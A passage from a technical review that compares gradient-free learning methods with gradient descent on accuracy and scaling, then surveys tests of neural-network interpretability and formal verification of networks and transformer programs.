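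Recursive feature machines let the kernel adapt to the task. As *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains, they alternate between solving a kernel regression by formula and changing how the kernel measures distance. The change comes from the slope of the fitted function with respect to its inputs, rather than its weights. For the delivery model, the slope is 3 minutes per kilometre and 5 minutes per stop, and the squared distance between two rounds becomes

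$$(3\,\Delta_{\text{km}}+5\,\Delta_{\text{stops}})^2$$

where the $\Delta$s are the differences in kilometres and stops. A round of 10 kilometres and 4 stops is now at distance zero from a round of 15 kilometres and 1 stop, because both take 50 minutes. An input that didn't affect the time would drop out of the comparison.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found that, on small greyscale images such as handwritten characters and clothes, kernel machines could be more accurate than fully connected networks and were competitive with LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. They also resisted deliberately misleading changes to the images better than the fully connected networks did. The paper recommends them "at least for simpler datasets".

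A related method sets several layers by formula. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, average the products of each pair of features over the training set, counting an example positively or negatively according to its label:

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,z_i z_i^\top$$

The layer keeps the directions in which $C$ is strongest (its leading eigenvectors), mixes them at random through a nonlinear step and passes the results on. The two-switch problem shows what this achieves. Code off and on as −1 and 1, and label an example 1 if exactly one switch is on and −1 otherwise. Then

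$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and its two leading directions are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. These are the sum and difference behind the counting and differencing networks, and here they come straight from the labels.

Dandi and colleagues tested the method on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. It beat random features, and it beat networks trained one layer at a time by gradient descent when data and training steps were scarce. They present it mainly as a theory of what gradient descent does early in training, so its advantage under those conditions is unsurprising. Separating two broad classes is also much easier than separating all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

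Hebbian methods have a longer record on the full ten-class task. Several older networks scored between 72% and 75%, and in 2023 SoftHebb reached 80.3%. In SoftHebb, units in the same layer compete, and those that respond most strongly to an image learn most from it. A separate classifier, trained by gradient descent, then classifies the image from their output. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SoftHebb with backpropagation on the same network design, with three convolutional layers. The table gives the percentage of test images each method classified correctly. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

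| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | 80.4 | 55.9 | 26.1 |
| Hebbian step sizes, backpropagated signs | 86.4 | 62.4 | 53.7 |
| Backpropagation | 87.0 | 63.6 | 58.8 |

SoftHebb is about 7 percentage points behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and 33 points behind on ImageNet. On a second design, another Hebbian method scored 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 19.4% on ImageNet, while backpropagation scored 84.7% and 56.6%.

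The middle row of the table is Hua and colleagues' own method, which uses a Hebbian rule to decide how far each weight moves but takes the direction from the sign of the backpropagated slope. It also does well on ResNet-50, a much deeper network, scoring 73.1% on ImageNet against 76.0% for backpropagation. But finding the signs requires a full backpropagation pass. When Hua and colleagues kept the signs and made every step the same size, the three-layer network still got 81.0% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than SoftHebb. The Hebbian rule therefore seems to lack mainly the direction of each change, which this method gets from gradient descent.

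Methods that don't use this signal have barely improved since 2023. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) reports 81.1% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it reports 40.3%, compared with 34.1% for SoftHebb. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) combines seven local rules to reach 80.1%. Its fixed first stage alone gets 61.4%, and adding a single Hebbian rule raises this to 71.0%. A convolutional network that also has 1.2 million weights scores about 86%.

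Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, reports 80.7% on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on MNIST without calculating any gradients, even for the final classification. Every unit in every layer is assigned to a class. Suppose a layer's four cat units have values of −3, 0.2, 2 and −0.1. The layer keeps the two largest in absolute value, sets the others to zero, and adds (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 to the cat score. The class with the highest total over all layers wins. If the image shows a cat but the dog score is above the cat score or too close to it, the training rule reinforces the active connections into cat units and suppresses those into dog units. The labels therefore guide every layer, but no layer receives an error calculated by another layer.

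### Time series and chaotic systems

Reservoirs perform best relative to gradient-trained models at forecasting. In *CogScale*, Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026) compared echo state networks, a type of reservoir, with six gradient-trained designs on 14 small artificial tasks, each at two difficulty levels. They fitted the reservoirs' readouts by ridge regression, so the comparison tests training by formula. The reservoirs had 1,000 or 10,000 trainable weights, and the other models had up to 100,000. The errors below are the lowest from any run, with the easier version first. They are mean squared errors for the Lorenz system and shares of wrong answers for the other tasks.

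| Task | Echo state | LSTM | Transformer (decoder only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the Lorenz system | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.08 |
| Repeating a sequence after a delay | 0.00 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Repeating only the marked symbols | 0.41 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.86 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.43 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Reservoirs are well suited to forecasting the Lorenz system because its near future is a smooth function of its recent past. The random units compute many nonlinear functions of recent inputs, so training only requires finding a linear combination of them that predicts well. Older inputs fade from the reservoir, but they add little to the forecast.

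Sorting and copying marked symbols are harder because the model must store inputs selectively. A reservoir's internal weights never change, so it isn't trained to keep marked symbols and let unmarked ones fade. Even when all inputs matter equally, its number of units limits its memory, which may be why it repeated short sequences perfectly and failed on longer ones.

Bendi-Ouis and colleagues attribute the reservoir's failures to its lack of backpropagation, which they say prevents it from developing complex internal representations. Their results only partly support this. The LSTM was trained with backpropagation but did worse than the reservoir at both kinds of copying. Transformers can access every earlier symbol directly, so some of their advantage must come from the network's design rather than from how its weights were found.

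Training by formula also involved a large search over settings. For each task, Bendi-Ouis and colleagues tried thousands of combinations of spectral radius, input scale and leak rate (how quickly the reservoir's state changes), compared with five learning rates for the gradient-trained models. Fitting any one readout is fast, but they never tested a reservoir with 100,000 trainable weights because the search would have taken too much computation.

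*ParalESN* (Pinna, Lagomarsini and colleagues, 2026) made reservoirs faster by removing the connections between units. Each unit multiplies its previous value by a fixed complex number and adds the new input, and a nonlinear step afterwards mixes the units. A computer can then process a whole sequence in parallel. Unlike Jaeger's networks, this design has an exact test for the echo state property, which holds if and only if each fixed number has a magnitude below 1.

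The design was tested on MNIST digits presented one pixel at a time, first in the normal order and then in a scrambled order that was the same for every image. The models in the table had about 160,000 weights each, except Mamba, a recent recurrent design, which had about 200,000. The table's training time and energy figures are for the normal order.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy, scrambled (%) | Minutes | Energy (kWh) |
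|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo state | 82.5 | 78.2 | 4.3 | 0.07 |
| ParalESN, several layers | 97.2 | 95.2 | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| LSTM | 97.5 | 92.8 | 80.8 | 1.02 |
| Mamba | 98.4 | 92.6 | 22.9 | 0.57 |
| Transformer | 98.4 | 97.4 | 141.0 | 1.81 |

ParalESN used about a thirty-sixth of the transformer's energy but made 1.75 times as many mistakes on the normal order. That trade-off could suit a cheap sensor. On forecasting, Pinna and colleagues compared their design only with other reservoirs, so those results don't show how it would perform against a forecaster trained by gradient descent.

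Some researchers have combined the two approaches. *Echo Flow Networks* (2025) reports that adding echo state networks improves transformer-based forecasters. In *Echo State Transformer* (2025), Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut give a transformer a fixed number of small reservoirs as its memory. The transformer applies attention to the reservoirs instead of to every earlier input, so each step takes the same amount of computation however long the sequence is. Training adjusts the attention weights, the spectral radii and the rule that sets each reservoir's leak rate.

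On a benchmark of 69 time-series tasks, this hybrid came first in classification, with an average accuracy of 74.1% against 73.7% for the runner-up, and first in anomaly detection, by a hundredth of a point. Although reservoirs are best known for forecasting, it came last of 13 models in long-term forecasting, with an error of 0.774 against 0.342 for the best. Because the hybrid learns mostly by gradient descent, its results are better evidence that random memories are useful than that formulas can replace training.

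### Evolution strategies

Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuning is the only example here of adjusting every weight in a large language model without calculating a gradient. But evolution strategies are closer to gradient descent than their name suggests. Take the one-weight model that predicts $wx$, with $w=0.5$, $x=2$ and a right answer of 3. Make two altered copies, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Their squared errors are 3.24 and 4.84, and the difference divided by the gap between the weights is

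$$\frac{3.24-4.84}{0.6-0.4}=-8$$

This is the same slope that gradient descent uses. When there are many weights, the two copies in each pair differ along a random direction, and comparing them gives the slope only along that direction. Averaging over many pairs estimates the whole slope, slightly smoothed by the size of the alterations. The estimate leads to the same kind of solution as gradient descent, so the weights should be no easier to read.

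The estimate is also very noisy. With $n$ random directions and a much larger number $d$ of weights, its typical similarity to the true slope is about $\sqrt{n/d}$, where 1 means identical direction. For 100 directions and a billion weights, that is 0.0003. Fine-tuning can still succeed, probably because only a few kinds of change affect the score of an already capable model, and noise in the other directions does little harm. Main training starts from random weights and lacks this advantage, which may be why it needs so many more copies.

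### How the gap changes with size

Developers rarely publish the sizes of frontier systems, but openly released language models passed a trillion weights in 2025. The largest kernel fit described above used up to five million images in ten classes, which gives up to 50 million coefficients, about 20,000 times fewer than a trillion. The largest ParalESN reservoirs had around 100,000 units, which gives about a million output weights for classifying ten digits. Quan and colleagues, and separately Fanì and Ersoy, solved for layers inside much larger models, but gradient descent had trained the rest of those models.

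The language experiments don't show how both kinds of model improve as they grow, which we would need to know to predict what would happen at larger sizes. When Ueda and colleagues made their reservoirs 64 times larger, the gap to the LSTM on BLiMP shrank from 11.6 points to 7.3, but they trained only one size of LSTM. Köster and Uchida varied the size of every model about tenfold and call scaling laws for reservoirs an important direction for further research. Both studies used gradient descent to fit the readouts.

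CogScale comes closest to showing how ridge-fitted reservoirs scale, because it tests them at two sizes. One task is to add up the marked numbers in a sequence. On the easier version, going from 1,000 to 10,000 trainable weights cut the reservoir's average error from 0.47 to 0.02, while the decoder-only transformer's fell from 0.56 to 0.15. On the harder version, the same increase cut the reservoir's error only from 0.85 to 0.71, while the transformer's fell from 0.70 to 0.01. Two sizes are too few to draw a curve, and the larger is a hundred million times smaller than a trillion-weight model.

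The missing experiment for language would take fairly little computation. For Ueda and colleagues' largest reservoir, the table $\Phi^\top\Phi$ would have 4.3 billion entries and take up about 17 gigabytes. Filling it from 100 million words would take a modern graphics processor a few hours, and solving the equations would take less time. Ridge regression doesn't produce probabilities, but researchers could still count how often its highest-scoring token is correct. They could do this for all seven reservoir sizes and for well-tuned transformers of matching sizes, and see whether the gap in accuracy narrows or widens as the models grow.

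## Tests of whether the resulting models can be read

Readability, unlike accuracy, has no standard test, and researchers have measured at least three things under that name. Some check whether a person who has read an explanation can predict what the model, or one part of it, will do. Some check whether a tool can recover a mechanism they already know. Others change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

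In much of the recent work, a language model makes the predictions instead of a person, because a large network has too many parts for people to check. A high score then shows that an explanation contains information, but not that a person could follow the whole model, which is what Lipton meant by simulatability.

### Networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers don't know the right explanation of an ordinary trained network, so they can't be sure whether an interpretability tool has found it. They can test the tool on a network compiled from a program, because the program is the correct explanation. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly to provide such tests.

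But compiled networks can make the test too easy. Tracr gives every variable its own entry in the residual stream and leaves almost every weight at zero, so a tool could find the mechanism just by listing the non-zero weights. Nothing in gradient descent requires variables to be kept apart like this. For a 2024 benchmark called InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues made more realistic test networks by training transformers with gradient descent to follow a given program internally. During training, they copied an internal value from one input's run into another's, and penalised the network if its output didn't change as the program's would after the same swap.

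*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) used this technique to test whether a tool can tell two mechanisms apart. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers in RASP to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct order, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so test scores would be little help in identifying which method a network uses.

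Their tool compares the networks' internal values instead. For networks A and B, it makes a variant of A by altering parts that don't affect A's behaviour, then checks whether A is more similar to its own variant than to B. If A and B work the same way, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it always happens, the score is 0. Pairs of sorting networks scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting network paired with a counting one scored 0.01.

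The tool also worked on ordinary language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models share one mechanism for this and that Pythia models, another open family, share a different one. The tool's scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. People could save a lot of work by studying a small model and applying the explanation to a larger one that scores as equivalent on the same task. But the tool doesn't identify the shared mechanism, so somebody still has to read one of the models to find it.

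### The same predictions from different mechanisms

A network that adds numbers on a clock with five hours, so that 3 + 4 = 2, could store a separate answer for each of the 25 pairs of numbers or apply one rule to all of them. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, shows how different these networks can be even when their predicted probabilities are identical.

The method counts the independent ways that changing the mechanism can change the predictions. Each list of scores for the five possible answers has four meaningful degrees of freedom, because adding the same number to all five scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The lookup table has 25 such lists and so allows 100 independent changes, while the shared rule has one list and allows four. On a clock with $p$ hours, the counts are $p^2(p-1)$ for the table and $p-1$ for the rule.

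Lžičař trained networks on this task and measured the predicted counts of 100 for an ordinary network and four for one designed to share a rule. But untrained networks with random weights gave the same counts at the two smallest clock sizes. The count therefore reflects what a network's design allows, and we can't use it to tell which method a network learned in training.

A second experiment used Tracr to compile two different programs for the same rule, "the previous token is a and the current one is b". The two networks gave the same output on every sequence of up to four tokens. Lžičař switched off a known variable inside a network, recorded how the output changed, and tested which pairs of directions in the residual stream could account for the change on new sequences. The compiler's pair accounted for the change almost perfectly, and pairs belonging to other variables had relative errors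 of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs had an error between 0.009 and 0.058, depending on the variable. At the network's final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. So an intervention with the expected effect is weak evidence for an explanation unless rival explanations fail the same test.

These results show that readability depends on more than the function. A person could learn the shared rule once, but would have to read 25 separate entries in the lookup table. The results don't refute 1a3orn's argument, because it concerns functions so complicated that even the clearest mechanism for them would be hard to read.

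### Plausible labels for random networks

For large trained networks, the most popular tool of recent years has been the sparse autoencoder. It relies on a hypothesis called superposition, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of internal values. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of internal values $x$ as a sum of candidate features:

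$$x\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Gradient descent chooses the directions $d_j$ and how to calculate the strengths $z_j$, most of which must be zero for any given $x$. A language model then reads passages where a particular $z_j$ is large and writes a label for feature $j$, such as "legal terminology".

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and to copies with random weights. To score a label, they showed a language model passages with tokens marked and asked whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. In a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

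A possible explanation is that text consists of many rare items, such as particular words, and that random layers preserve this structure. Heap and colleagues show that this is plausible but do not establish the cause. They also found that features in random networks responded mostly to one or a few particular tokens, even in late layers, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract ideas.

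A sparse autoencoder run on a reservoir, or on another model with fixed random features, could produce thousands of sensible labels without showing that the model is readable. Many of the labels might be accurate, but the features existed before the readout was fitted, so the labels describe the input as it passes through a random network. Everything that such a model has learned is in its readout weights, so a test of readability has to check whether those weights can be explained.

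Sparse autoencoders may not find the right features in trained networks either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four leading types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common.

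The researchers then trained autoencoders on two open language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their feature labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether changing a feature changes the model's output in the intended way, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Both tests therefore barely distinguished a mostly random set of features from a learned one. The test with known directions revealed this problem, which is a good reason to build more networks whose mechanism is known.

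### Readable networks from gradient descent

Any claim that avoiding gradient descent makes networks readable has to be tested against the most readable models that gradient descent can produce. One approach is to train a network normally and then translate it into a program. Huang and colleagues' decompiler starts with a translation that is exact if the network's normalisation layers behave linearly. The translation begins with two variables, the tokens and their positions, and adds a variable for every path information can take through the network.

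The exact program is too long to read. With four attention heads per layer, the two variables become 11 after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same rule gives nearly 50 trillion variables. The decompiler therefore simplifies the program in stages, removing variables that hardly affect the output and replacing the remaining matrices with standard operations where it can. One of the resulting programs finds the majority token by comparing counts, and another checks brackets by counting them.

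Decompiling happens after training, so it doesn't reduce the network's accuracy. But Huang and colleagues accept a program as faithful if it matches all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. This standard is good enough for learning how a network usually works, but not for ruling out rare failures. The method also failed on networks that couldn't handle inputs longer than those they were trained on, and these unreliable networks may be the ones an auditor most needs to understand.

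OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are designed to be readable from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* measures readability by removing as much of a network as possible while it can still do a simple task. On average, the remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with a similar loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. The comparison doesn't account for the larger size a sparse model needs to match a dense one, since forcing weights to zero reduces a model's capability.

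*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a single non-zero weight has a purpose that someone can state, which is closer to Lipton's decomposability. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models did, far more than in dense ones. The models included a small transformer that writes code and two models of simple stories, one sparse and one dense. All are much smaller than modern language models. To interpret larger models, OpenAI's researchers have trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps called bridges that convert the internal values of one into those of the other. In principle, a person could then read the sparse model to learn about the dense one.

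The start-up Guide Labs tried a larger scale in 2026 with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Gradient descent trains it to make its predictions through a layer of concepts. People named some of the concepts before training, others emerged during training, and a remainder carries whatever the concepts miss. The model adds together the concepts' contributions to each prediction, so anyone can calculate how much each concept contributed and switch it off. This makes the last step about as readable as a linear model with named features, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers compute whether a concept is present, and whatever passes through the remainder has no name.

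### The claim that ordinary neurons are already legible

Sparse autoencoders, weight sparsity and concept layers are all based on the assumption that the hidden units (neurons) of an ordinary network are hard to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption is mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, had earlier helped produce some of the best-known evidence for superposition.

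A neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or negative value, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate half-neuron. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of half-neurons had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

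Part of the change comes from how one defines a single job for a neuron. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these inputs unrelated. Similarly, a well-known neuron in the early image network InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on the chosen thresholds and treats it as a rough guide.

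In a more controlled comparison from the InceptionV1 work, Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training images the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe individual neurons. Using these descriptions, another language model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, since passages that activate a neuron for Colorado,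 for example, should be easy to tell from random ones. Heap and colleagues' random networks also show that simple labels can score well.

A harder test was to switch a neuron off and then replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description. Switching the neuron off raises the loss, and the replacement undid 73% of the damage it could have undone. A description that only sounded plausible would probably not do this, because the predicted values have to be right for the model's later calculations. The result applies only to strong activations, and the descriptions are less precise for weaker ones.

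Another November study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), supports Cammarata by looking at what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. It describes a neuron in an eight-billion-weight Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron adds the name "John" to the output. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Superposition may still exist elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where saving space matters more, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

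Other researchers doubt that any of this makes large models understandable. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside a leading model is understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Cammarata agrees that the work isn't a full solution and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

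The combinations could be the harder problem, because a model uses so many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, reading the descriptions for a single token at one per second would take more than three days. Ordinary networks may therefore be more decomposable than most researchers believed, but still far from simulatable.

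A description based on ordinary text might also miss what a neuron does with unusual inputs that nobody has tried. This matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, one of the original aims of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appears. Tigges and colleagues partly address this problem. They used their descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions can extend beyond the observed examples, at least to stronger versions of them.

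### Where the readability comes from

In several of these comparisons, every network was trained by gradient descent, and some other factor made a large difference to readability. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense transformers comes from sparsity. Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 differ in architecture. Huang and colleagues could decompile the networks that had learned a general method for a simple task, but not the others.

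Without these advantages, avoiding gradient descent seems to do much less to make a model readable. A random-feature model has a formula for its readout, but its million features have no meaning. Forward Projection puts a label prediction into every hidden layer, but those predictions were little better than chance at locating the diagnostic parts of an ECG.

The best evidence that gradient descent itself harms readability is still the Tracr experiment, in which gradient descent compressed a compiled sorting network and the network's layers stopped matching the program. InterpBench is evidence against this, because it used gradient descent to produce networks that followed a known program. However, its training goal rewarded them for following the program, which an ordinary loss does not.

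Knowing the program a network implements seems to help most in reading it, but networks with known programs are usually also small and sparse. Astra's Breakout network, for example, is very sparse and follows a plan that fits in one sentence. Goworek and colleagues compared it with a PPO network that was not sparse and whose training did not encourage sparsity. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a known program from the effect of having so few weights.

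## What can be formally verified

A verifier can prove that a network has a certain property even if nobody can interpret the network. It takes the finished weights, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have, then searches the set for an input that breaks the property. It finds one, proves that there is none, or runs out of time.

Testing can find such an input but can rarely rule one out. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) examines how many labelled examples it takes to be certain that a transformer computes the intended function, if we know only its design. Some functions need only a manageable number. But if the transformer might have one more attention head and a slightly wider residual stream, these functions can require exponentially many examples. A verifier avoids this problem because it also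 uses the weights.

### Bounding a linear readout

Suppose a readout has weights $w_i$, and we know that each feature stays between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The output is highest when every feature with a positive weight is at its maximum and every feature with a negative weight is at its minimum. It is lowest the other way round, so it can never change by more than

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,(u_i-l_i)$$

If both features lie between 0 and 1, the output of the ridge readout with two weights of 0.75 can change by at most 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

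The sum of the absolute readout weights can also bound the output of an echo state network. Tanh keeps every unit between −1 and 1, so if the readout uses only those units, the size of the output cannot exceed that sum. The bound holds for any inputs and however long the network runs, but it does not guarantee that the output is correct at any step.

The bound is often too loose because it lets each feature vary independently. In the counting network for two dimmers, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1, and the output is $h_1-2h_2$. The formula allows a change of 2 + 2 = 4, from −2 to 2. But an output of −2 would require $h_2=1$ while $h_1=0$, which is impossible because $h_2$ switches on only when the dimmers add up to more than 1.

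Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. Let $s$ be the sum of the dimmers. If $s\le1$, then $h_2$ is off and the output is $s$. If $s>1$, the output is $s-2(s-1)=2-s$. In both cases the output lies between 0 and 1, so the largest change is 1.

The best verifiers work in much this way. They calculate a bound, and if it is too loose, they split the problem into two cases, one with a particular unit on and one with it off. Some units are always on or always off for the inputs in question and need no split, but 300 undecided units could require up to $2^{300}$ cases.

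### Why verification is NP-complete

In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) studied the problem of deciding whether at least one input that satisfies a given set of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies a second set. If the second set describes a fault, solving the problem shows whether any of those inputs can cause it. They proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, repairing flaws in an influential earlier proof.

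A claimed fault is easy to check. Once we know which units are on, the whole network is linear, and a standard algorithm quickly determines whether a faulty input with that pattern exists. Finding the right pattern is the hard part, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle asks for true or false values that meet 50 conditions, one of which is "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this condition becomes

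$$1-\max(0,\;1-a-(1-b)-c)$$

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up all 50 gives a network whose output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra units make sure that every input is exactly 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does. The problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

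The verifier receives only the finished network and the inequalities, so this result holds whether the weights came from gradient descent, a formula or a compiler. The hard networks in the proof are themselves compiled, and every weight in them has a known purpose. A person could read the 50 conditions directly from the network and still be unable to tell whether its output can ever reach 50.

But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and some networks are easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. A method that produces small networks, or networks with few undecided units, could therefore make verification easier. Gradient descent can also train networks to be easier to verify.

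### How large a network verifiers can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on many kinds of networks. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16. Each property concerned small changes to one given image, affecting anything from a single pixel to the whole picture, so the proofs do not cover other images.

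One benchmark tested two much smaller networks, both vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, over 100,000 times fewer than an eight-billion-parameter language model. They classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, because its organisers had removed most cases with a known counterexample. The competition marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks incorrect. Two other benchmarks included larger networks with transformer layers, but those networks had only four or five inputs.

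Some properties cover a much wider range of situations. One benchmark tests whether a controller's safety certificate holds in every state within set limits. Its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and three tools settled all 12 cases. Three tools also settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks that compute turning instructions for aircraft and have 300 hidden units each. The time limit was about two minutes per question, whereas some of the original checks took days.

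Verification tools can solve moderately sized problems even though the worst case is hard. The competition included 100 networks that encode random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools gave the correct answer for all 100.

The competition also included image classifiers trained by gradient descent to be easier to verify. One classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

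Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers and 94 of NeuralSAT's as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such answers. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

### Proofs about transformer programs

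These verifiers need a fixed number of inputs, while a text can have any length. One solution is to verify a program instead. C-RASP, a relative of the RASP language that Tracr compiles, describes what transformers can compute by counting. A program that recognises balanced square brackets, with the notation simplified, is:

```
opened   = count("[")
closed   = count("]")
broken   = opened < closed
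balanced = (count(broken) = 0) and (opened = closed)
```

Each count covers all positions up to the current one, and the program accepts a text if the last line is true at the end of the text. It accepts "" and rejects "][", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but starts with a closing one.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. The verifier translates each program into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, where every count becomes a running total that goes up by 1 whenever its condition holds. Kind2, a model checker for systems that run over time, then either proves a given property for texts of every length, finds a text that breaks it, or fails to reach an answer. The verifier can check whether a program accepts every text or none, whether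 two programs accept exactly the same texts, and whether one program accepts every text that another accepts.

They also search for programs without using gradients, changing one rule at a time. They keep changes that reduce the errors on labelled examples and occasionally keep others. For balanced brackets, a search using only examples found a program that was right on 99.5% of new texts. In a second test, they searched for a small program equivalent to a given one. Whenever Kind2 found a text on which the two programs differed, they added it to the examples. After 21 rounds, the search found a program that Kind2 proved equivalent.

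The benchmark had 18 formal languages, such as balanced brackets and texts with a majority of one letter. Within 300 seconds per language, the search found a provably equivalent program for 15 of them, and verification took 10 to 91 seconds. In a harder task, the program had to fit labelled examples and accept only texts that a partial specification allowed. The search succeeded for 11 languages, and verification took 6 to 48 seconds.

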